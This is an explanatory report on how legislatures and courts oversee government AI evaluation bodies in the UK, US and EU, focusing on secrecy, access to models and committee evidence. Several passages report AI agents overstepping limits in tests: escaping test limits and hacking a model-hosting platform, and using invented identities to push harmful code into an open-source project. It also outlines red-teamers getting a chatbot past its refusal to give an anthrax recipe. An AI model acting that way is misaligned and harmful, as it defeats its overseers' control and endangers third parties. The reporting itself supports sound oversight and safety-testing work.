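# Parliamentary and judicial oversight of government AI safety evaluation bodies

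## Who tests AI models for governments, and whom they answer to

Government AI evaluation bodies are public offices that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. The main ones in Europe and North America are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the testing centre in the US Commerce Department (CAISI until autumn 2026, CAISSI since) and the European Commission's AI Office. All three date from the winter of 2023–24. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

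All three bodies belong to the executive branch. Ministers and officials see the findings first, and legislators and judges mostly see what those officials or the companies decide to release. A legislative committee that doubts an evaluation usually has no access to the model, and few of its members would know how to test it.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Many leading models run only on servers that the developer controls, so testers need the developer's permission. The most useful tests require access before public release, which officials call pre-deployment access. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced a model named Mythos but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. The Indian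 Express reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Even when developers grant access, they do not tell AISI's researchers how they built and trained their top models. Testers do not need permission for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

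The testers then decide what to measure. Some tests measure capability, such as AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could complete the attack much faster. Other tests examine behaviour, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently. Much of AISI's work is on safeguards, the protections that should make a model refuse harmful requests.

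A New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts test a chatbot's safeguards by red-teaming, which means playing the attacker. The experts asked for the ingredients of anthrax, and the chatbot declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

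*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent, summarised two years of the institute's testing. Between one generation of models and the next, the time red-teamers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules, a rough measure of progress, rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The figure depends on who is attacking and with what tools, so it is a poor guide to how long a richer or more patient attacker would need. AISI also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

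After the runs, the testers report to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the newspaper that companies try to fix the problem and then "report something back to us". AISI also briefs its own government, including the national security agencies. It may then publish its findings, but it doesn't have to. AISI released its Mythos findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it now publishes its Frontier AI Trends Report regularly, but it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Developers also publish some results in system cards, the documents in which they report their own and outside tests of a model.

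### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. Sunak's stated reason for the institute, however, is that these companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". He announced the institute in November 2023 at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

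No act of Parliament creates AISI or defines its duties, so ministers can rename, redirect or move it by announcement. They have done all three since 2025. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work would not change. He also gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and the department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

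Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and promised to keep both Houses informed of the institute's work. Later ministers can choose whether to honour that promise, and Kyle has since left the post. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department, and the government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the Prime Minister.

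Responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption moved to the same department as AISI, so that department is now responsible both for AISI and for getting civil servants to use the AI it tests. Kanishka Narayan, the minister of state for AI, attends cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* At the time of the move, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

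The institute also has a personal link to the Prime Minister through Jade Leung, who until the end of September 2026 was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then became its vice-chair and the security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the new unit that drives the government's AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This arrangement gives ministers expert advice quickly, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell the testers' findings from government policy.

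AISI has about 100 staff, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up far larger pay at AI companies. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined. The newspaper's figure of £360m in government backing must cover several years, because other reporters' comparisons with the American centre imply about £60m to £67m a year. The institute has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or repair a fault.

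### CAISI, now CAISSI

The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, when the leading companies had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a post published the next day by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the date of the announcement. The centre remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency (NIST, 2025).

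The second renaming is harder to date, but it most likely happened between 29 September and 12 October 2026. After a White House lunch with the heads of AI companies on 29 September, Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. A Reuters report of 12 October, published by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, already used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

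NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's remit. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden weaknesses. It is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government and is responsible for guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Because the same office tests American companies' models and argues for those companies abroad, a legislator who reads a favourable assessment has reason to ask whether the advocacy role influenced it.

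Congress has not written CAISI's role into law. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies therefore has a legal duty to listen to it. When the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier. Its findings seem to have had little influence compared with the views of Treasury, White House and Commerce officials. The article's account of these events relies partly on unnamed sources, but the legal point does not depend on them.

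CAISI has little funding and no permanent director. It receives $10m a year, and a loan from a federal technology fund brought its 2026 total to about $15m. According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times that funding and more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI has about thirty people. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

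It has also become unclear who directs the centre day to day. The Reuters report relayed a claim by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account in November, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Critics quoted in the article feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funds. The article describes CAISSI as an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, which overstates its independence, since NIST calls it "NIST's Center" and lends it a director.

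### The AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, inside its directorate-general for digital policy. The office has no separate legal personality and gets its staff and money from the Commission. The Commission counted more than 125 staff there in 2025, but many of them work on research funding, industrial policy and the use of AI in public services, so the number doesn't measure the office's testing capacity.

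The EU AI Office has a different legal basis from the British and American bodies. The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024, makes the Commission the supervisor of general-purpose AI models, the broad kind that underlies chatbots, and the Commission acts through the AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from a developer, require access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses.

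AISI and CAISI can test a closed model only if its developer agrees. The AI Office can issue a legally binding decision to get access, though it needs enough staff to use what it obtains. The difference may be hard to see in ordinary times, because companies have voluntarily given AISI and CAISI a good deal of access. It becomes clear when a developer declines, offers an older version of the model or leaves too little time before release, because AISI and CAISI can then only complain or go without.

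### The chain of accountability

Information and answerability run along the same line, from the developer towards the public:

developer → evaluation body → minister → legislature → public

Each party passes its findings to the one on its right, owes that party an explanation in law or by custom, and depends on the one on its left for the facts. Economists call this an information asymmetry, because one side knows things that the other needs and cannot check. In the EU, the Commission takes the minister's place and answers to the European Parliament. In the United States, accountability is now split. CAISSI formally answers through NIST to the commerce secretary, but in practice part of it reportedly answers to two White House officials. Since October 2026 there has also been a Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces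 formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A congressional committee that wants to know who made a decision about testing may therefore have to ask several offices.

In late November 2026, AISI's warnings about AI publicly reached Parliament through the Prime Minister. AISI wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November about the growing risks of advanced AI, and the next day he quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees. According to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, AISI's central judgement was that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". The institute also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable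 systems.

The letter, AI Security Institute (2026), went up on the government's website that afternoon, with the Prime Minister's Office as its publisher. According to The Straits Times, Burnham drew on it to argue for an international agreement in 2027. 10 Downing Street said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that he had asked the institute to publish it. MPs thus received the testers' advice within a day, because the Prime Minister wanted them to have it in support of a policy he was announcing. At four pages, the letter is too short to include the test data a sceptical reader would need to check the institute's judgement.

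In a more ordinary case, in April 2026, a member asked the government what it thought of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI should mostly be regulated at the point of use, that AISI had tested over 30 models, and that its findings had led to "tangible changes" before release. He did not name a model that had changed, describe a change, or say whether assessments should be compulsory. The reply may be accurate, but the member had no means of checking it.

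Courts have no fixed place in this line of accountability. A judge becomes involved only when someone brings a case, and then decides whether the body or the minister acted lawfully. The court would normally leave it to the body or the minister to decide whether a model is dangerous.

Much of the public argument about AI oversight concerns developers. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk. The companies that signed Trump's voluntary accord in September 2026 promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. Such measures may make models safer, but they leave open who checks AISI or CAISSI. Overseeing an evaluation body means checking whether it tested the right things, reported what it found, resisted pressure from its minister and kept a proper distance from the companies. The two kinds of oversight affect each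 other, since a body that cannot compel a developer to provide access can always give its legislature the honest excuse that it never saw the model.

### The tools of oversight

Legislatures, auditors, citizens and courts have a handful of instruments for the purpose, and none of them was designed with AI testing in mind.

- A parliamentary question asks a minister for information or action, and the minister replies on the record.
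- At a hearing, a committee questions ministers, officials or outside witnesses, usually in public.
- A document demand is an order from a committee or a chamber to hand over papers, which the US Congress can back with a subpoena.
- Budget control is the legislature's power to grant money, refuse it or attach conditions to it.
- In an audit, an independent office such as the UK's National Audit Office, the US Government Accountability Office or the European Court of Auditors examines how a body spent its money and what it achieved.
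- Freedom of information law lets anyone request official records, with exemptions for matters such as national security and trade secrets.
- Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, as distinct from whether it chose wisely.

The American budget shows how crude these oversight tools can be. In June 2026 some members of the House science committee wanted the AI Security and Innovation Act to authorise more money for CAISI, closer to the $100m in a separate draft bill. Transformer reported that a procedural rule capped the amount at $20m, which is what the bill now authorises. The bill would also write the centre's role into law. Even with that funding and a legal mandate, CAISI would have well under half of AISI's annual funding and still no power to compel access.

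### Four views and what divides them

People who agree that somebody should hold these bodies to account disagree about who should do it and how. Some favour confidential testing under ministerial control, arguing that developers share more with testers who keep secrets and that the minister already answers to the legislature. Others argue that ministers pass on too little, and would let legislators or their cleared staff read the results and question the testers directly. Supporters of a statutory regulator want legislation to define the body's duties and give it power over developers, so that courts and committees have a definite basis for holding it to account. Others would rely on independent verifiers controlled by neither the developer nor the responsible minister. Many proposals combine a regulator with such verifiers. For example, the draft bill that includes the $100m for CAISI would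 have the centre license and oversee private auditors of AI models.

The disagreement is partly about values, especially how much secrecy a democracy should tolerate for the sake of security. More of it is about facts, such as whether legislators can tell when a minister's account leaves something out, and how much a test proves if the developer chose the model version, schedule and terms. Direct access is of little use to legislators who cannot understand what they read, and a statutory duty achieves little if judges defer to the government whenever it pleads national security. The case for ministerial control depends on the assumptions that developers would share less with a body that answered to more people, and that a minister who receives bad news will pass it on.

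## The case for confidential testing under ministerial control

AISI and CAISSI cannot make a developer hand over a closed model, so they learn only what developers choose to show them. The case for confidentiality starts from this dependence, because a company that expects its tester to pass every weakness to a committee or the press has good reason to show less. It might share only the finished model and no internal documents. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), but Narayan, the AI minister, describes the testing as "voluntary collaboration".

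In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that the public never gets, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, while they looked for ways to bypass them. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. A tester who first sees a model after release may find the same faults, but others may have found them by then too.

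There are also security and commercial reasons to keep test results secret. When AISI finds a way past a model's safeguards, a description of the method is as useful to a criminal as to the developer until the developer fixes the fault. Testers also learn commercially sensitive information, such as what an unreleased model can do and when the company plans to launch it. If an institute leaked this information, the company might not let it test the next model.

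On this view the institute is still accountable, because the minister in charge answers to Parliament. Narayan and two other ministers took questions on AI from the Commons Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026 (transcript in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, sent Narayan a list of questions and gave him two weeks to reply (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). One was whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A minister can also weigh a finding against intelligence and diplomatic concerns that the testers may not know about.

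Even some critics accept part of this argument. The Commons committee that called in November for a separate statutory regulator still wanted ministers to decide what risks society should accept, because they are accountable to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

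### What ministers tell Parliament

The UK government has given its reasons for confidentiality in a few short written answers. On 2 January 2026 a member noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI pre-deployment access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI tests or can access, "due to commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow.

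A second member asked on 20 February what information the department held on AISI's assessment of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Narayan's answer of 5 March repeated the refusal almost word for word but left out the sentence about publishing results. The text is in *Grok* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces the parliamentary record. His answer of 10 February, also on Parallel Parliament, had been slightly more forthcoming. Asked on 29 January whether AISI had assessed Grok for harms before its launch, he gave the same refusal but added that AISI works with developers to improve safeguards when it finds vulnerabilities. His addition reflects the argument that fixing flaws confidentially gives the public a safer model, even if people never learn what was wrong.

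The refusals cover more information than the reasons given for them justify. An attacker would learn very little from knowing whether AISI tested Grok, as long as the method and any unrepaired faults stay secret. The commercial argument for secrecy is strong before a launch but much weaker afterwards. The January question was about access to models before "their public release", and once a model is released, its launch date is no longer secret. A developer that had refused access might be embarrassed if this became known, but that is a poor reason to keep Parliament uninformed.

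Ministers also comment on particular models when it suits them. On 15 April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told business leaders in an open letter that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that she also cited AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. In May a minister praised the institute in Parliament for its work with Anthropic on Mythos before deployment, according to Westminster Brief.

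The best defence of this inconsistency is that confidentiality belongs to the developer, who may waive it. Anthropic itself had announced Mythos. According to Transformer, Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable lists vulnerabilities that AISI found, as does OpenAI's for GPT-5.6. But if disclosure depends on the developer's consent, the minister could say so and tell members which developers had refused. The members had also asked about particular models, not for the constant updates that "running commentary" suggests.

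### The American version

Washington moved towards secrecy more abruptly. In June 2026 administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented an executive order President Trump had signed the week before. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. This account comes from unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt is well attested, since Congress began asking about it in August, but the claim that Cairncross was behind it has weaker support.

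Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had pushed for security to count for more in model evaluation. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think-tank RUSI, their order provides for a voluntary preview in which the US government sees certain models before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. The preview gives agencies time to protect their own systems, and publishing what a model can attack before they have done so would undercut that.

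That is a good argument for delay, but not for an indefinite halt. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, yet by November the centre was still not publishing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework itself was still secret on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. When the Journal asked about the halt in June, the White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied, without giving a security reason, that the administration was "working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

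The secrecy also extended to the existence of agreements. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test new models before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Unnamed sources told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal until the executive order was complete.

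The developers do not seem to have asked for any of this. OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's power and publicly called for it to have more resources and duties, even though the centre had until then published assessments of models. OpenAI may not care whether the centre publishes, but a company that feared publicity above all would probably not have defended it then.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, described the reporting line to the White House as informal in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An informal line is harder to oversee than a formal transfer, because a committee can't point to an order or a named superior when it asks who changed a report. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan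 Center for Justice, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He said such consequential decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally set up the Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks. Neither former official claimed that anyone had altered a finding, so the objection for now concerns the opportunity and motive to do so. A supporter could fairly reply that testers are no use if the president's staff ignore them, and CAISI's findings had little influence when it was further from the White House.

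### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

The events of September 2026 are the best available test of whether confidentiality secures access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

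AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", but he did not explain why. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter, in which he also said that AISI talked daily with developers, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him crediting AISI's "trusted relationships" with letting it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". He was defending AISI with an argument from trust that Anthropic's exclusion of non-US organisations had called into question.

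The loss was real but limited. Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which is generally available, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. Without early access, AISI could not look for faults in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch, or check Anthropic's own simulations in advance. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour.

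The evidence for the American government's involvement comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. Sources from both governments agree, so the request very probably happened, but their accounts do not prove that it caused Anthropic's decision three weeks earlier.

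On 12 October, The Indian Express reported, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He did not name the other models. Gemini is Google's, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked about access, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was, but that after talks with the Americans he was very confident that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models". The announcement confirms that AISI had access to at least one new American model. It doesn't establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or that Washington had withdrawn its request.

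### Publicity or foreign policy

The timing somewhat supports the idea that AISI lost its access because of publicity. A few weeks before the launch, the institute had published an account of unauthorised behaviour in cyber tests. Ticong reports that its researchers recorded 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the test did not resemble commercial use. Anthropic could reasonably have found the episode embarrassing. It might also have become wary of such tests for safety reasons, since it paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards.

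Other evidence suggests that publicity was not why Anthropic skipped the tests of Mythos 5.1. AISI's August findings also covered OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, yet OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. In April AISI promptly published its results on the first Mythos model, including that the model finished the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, and Anthropic still gave the institute Mythos 5. In December 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, which AISI lists on its website, and OpenAI was still giving AISI early access almost two years later.

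Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from everyone abroad, including bodies that had published nothing embarrassing about its models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had begun testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it did not get the new model either. An American policy of reviewing models first would explain this wider exclusion, but punishment for AISI's report would not. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who thinks that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, called the episode "just the start of what is to come". His reading fits the June order, with its exclusive preview, and that month's temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

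Foreign policy is therefore the better explanation, though it does not account for two facts. AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US government review, and it tested Astra just as Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. American officials may have finished with those models before AISI received them, since the reported request concerned the order of testing, not a permanent ban. Anthropic has not explained its decision publicly, so it may have had more than one motive.

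If this reading is right, British discretion could not have preserved AISI's access. The government had refused to give a running commentary since January, and AISI still lost access to a model when another government wanted to see it first. Defenders of confidentiality can reply that it is necessary even if it isn't sufficient, and that developers would share even less with a tester that told Parliament everything. Nothing in the dispute refutes that, but the Mythos 5.1 case doesn't support it either, because it doesn't show a developer cutting off a tester that disclosed more while still supplying one in the same position that disclosed less. The American experience doesn't provide that evidence either, because CAISI fell silent on its own government's orders, and that government can put pressure on American companies that Britain cannot.

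The dispute also showed how ministers answer to Parliament under pressure. On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the Prime Minister in the Commons about the withheld model. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer, and pointed to Narayan's seat in cabinet, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. News that AISI had tested Astra came from a Cabinet Office statement to journalists. MPs learned more from a letter that de Zoete, an official, sent to a committee chair, and even that chair had trouble reaching the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members were away.

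## The case for giving legislatures direct access

Supporters of direct access think that a body whose findings shape national decisions should answer to elected members directly, not only through the minister who sees those findings first. A committee chair who waits two months to meet the country's AI testers will have difficulty finding out what a minister has left out. In a mild version of direct access, the testers would appear before a committee regularly and send it their reports when they send them to ministers. In a stronger version, members or their cleared staff could read the results and question the people who ran the tests without asking a minister's permission.

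Supporters of direct access mainly argue that the minister who speaks for AISI has other interests. The minister also wants businesses and civil servants to adopt AI, and has to negotiate with Washington over access to models, so he may have reasons to stress one finding over another, without saying anything false. A tester can also explain how confident the institute is and what it had no time to examine, which a short ministerial answer usually leaves out. And Parliament has to decide whether voluntary access is good enough or whether the law should require companies to provide it. It can't decide that well if the only people who know which companies refused access are the ministers defending the voluntary system.

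Critics usually reply that an official should not answer to both a minister and the legislature. If an official can contradict the minister in public, each can blame the other for a failure, and the minister may stop asking for frank advice. British practice has mostly followed this reasoning.

### How Commons committees get evidence

The House of Commons gives its select committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". Witnesses normally come when invited. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a formal summons, and if that fails it can report the refusal to the House, which may treat it as a contempt of Parliament. A finding of contempt has very little practical effect. The Commons last fined anybody in 1666. In April 2019 it formally admonished Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to appear before a committee investigating disinformation,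 and that July he became the new Prime Minister's chief adviser. Committees cannot summon members of either House, so ministers attend by convention.

The tighter limit on AISI's staff is the Osmotherly Rules, a set of government guidelines that Parliament has never approved. Under these rules, officials give evidence on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. Since 2014 the rules have included a presumption that a minister will agree when a committee asks for a named official, but the minister makes the final choice. Even if a committee insists that the official attend, the minister can still instruct the official how to answer.

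Some officials already answer to Parliament directly without the system breaking down. The permanent secretary of a department, its most senior civil servant, is personally accountable to Parliament for how the department spends its money. The Public Accounts Committee, which works from the reports of the National Audit Office, could therefore ask the Cabinet Office whether AISI gives value for money and expect more than the minister's view. It would not normally ask whether the government's policy on disclosing test results is right.

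Parliament went further with the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster. A 2011 act gives it a right to the government information it needs and requires it to lay its reports before Parliament. The Commons Treasury Committee can also veto the appointment of its chair. A similar act would help AISI in its relations with ministers but not with developers, because companies hold most of the information it needs.

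The House as a whole has a stronger tool, the humble address, in which it asks the monarch to have ministers hand over specified papers. Governments accept that such a motion binds them. In November 2018 the Commons used one to demand the Attorney General's legal advice on the Brexit withdrawal agreement. Ministers published a summary instead. On 4 December the House found them in contempt by 311 votes to 293, and they released the full advice the next day.

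MPs could in principle use an address to demand a list of the developers that have refused AISI access. But a government with its own majority, which the government of 2018 lacked, can normally vote such a motion down. An address also covers only papers the government holds, so it would not produce anything a developer had kept from AISI.

### Three years of questions about AISI

On 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit ended, MPs held a hearing on its results and the new institute. The witnesses were Matt Clifford, who had represented the Prime Minister at the summit, and Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT. Clifford described an agreement under which nine leading developers would let governments test their next models before release, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said companies should not do this testing alone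 because they lack the knowledge to test for the most extreme national security threats and would face very large commercial pressure to release early.

Stephen Metcalfe, a member of the committee, asked whether a model might learn from the testers' questions and so help an attacker. Clifford replied that the institute had "logging-free access", which meant that companies would not use its inputs in any future version of a model. So within a week of the summit, members had the main terms of the voluntary system on the record, including one that few of them would have known to ask about. But Clifford was leaving the job two days later and would not be responsible for whether the companies kept their word. In September 2026, Onwurah asked Narayan how the government had assessed conflicts of interest before it let Clifford take a senior role at Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a government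 research funding agency.

By May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee doubted that the agreement was holding. In its last report before the general election, it raised concerns that the institute had been unable to get some models for testing before release. It called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report the developer's justification, according to the committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The concerns came from articles in Politico, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee was relying on journalists for a basic fact about a public body, even though it had the power to send for papers. It also asked the government to lay quarterly reviews of its approach to AI regulation before Parliament, which would have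 given members a regular chance to ask questions.

Labour won the election that July. When members asked in 2026 which companies had given AISI access, Narayan refused to say, although the committee had recommended disclosure. The closest thing to that disclosure was a letter about Mythos 5.1 from de Zoete, an official, to Byrne, and it gave no justification.

The Treasury Committee took up frontier AI models with organisations that have to defend against what the models can do. On 25 June 2026 it wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber defence (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). It wrote to the Bank of England the same day. The Bank's governor replied on 9 July that the committee was right about the risk to cybersecurity, and pointed it to two publications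 the Bank had issued that week (Bailey, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, 2026).

The National Cyber Security Centre (2026) replied on 16 July, three weeks after the committee's letter, and the committee published both letters on 2 September. If part of an intelligence agency can reply that quickly, and in a form fit to publish, security is a poor explanation for AISI's failure to confirm a meeting in almost eight weeks. However, asking for a written reply is a much smaller request than asking to see test results, and the public waited nearly seven weeks to see this exchange.

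In July, Byrne's committee had asked for a meeting with AISI and held what he called the final panel of its inquiry on AI and the workforce. In his letter of 7 September, Byrne told de Zoete that AISI's evidence was central to concluding that inquiry. He wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", sent a copy to Narayan and asked for an answer by 15 September, though he had no quick way to enforce that deadline.

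He also wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later. He welcomed the committee's plan for a hearing on trust and AI security, confirmed that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

AISI eventually appeared before the committee on 13 October, when de Zoete gave public evidence alongside Cat Little, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, a director general in the business department. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the witnesses. The committee announced a new inquiry the next day but did not say whether the separate meeting it had requested in July had also taken place.

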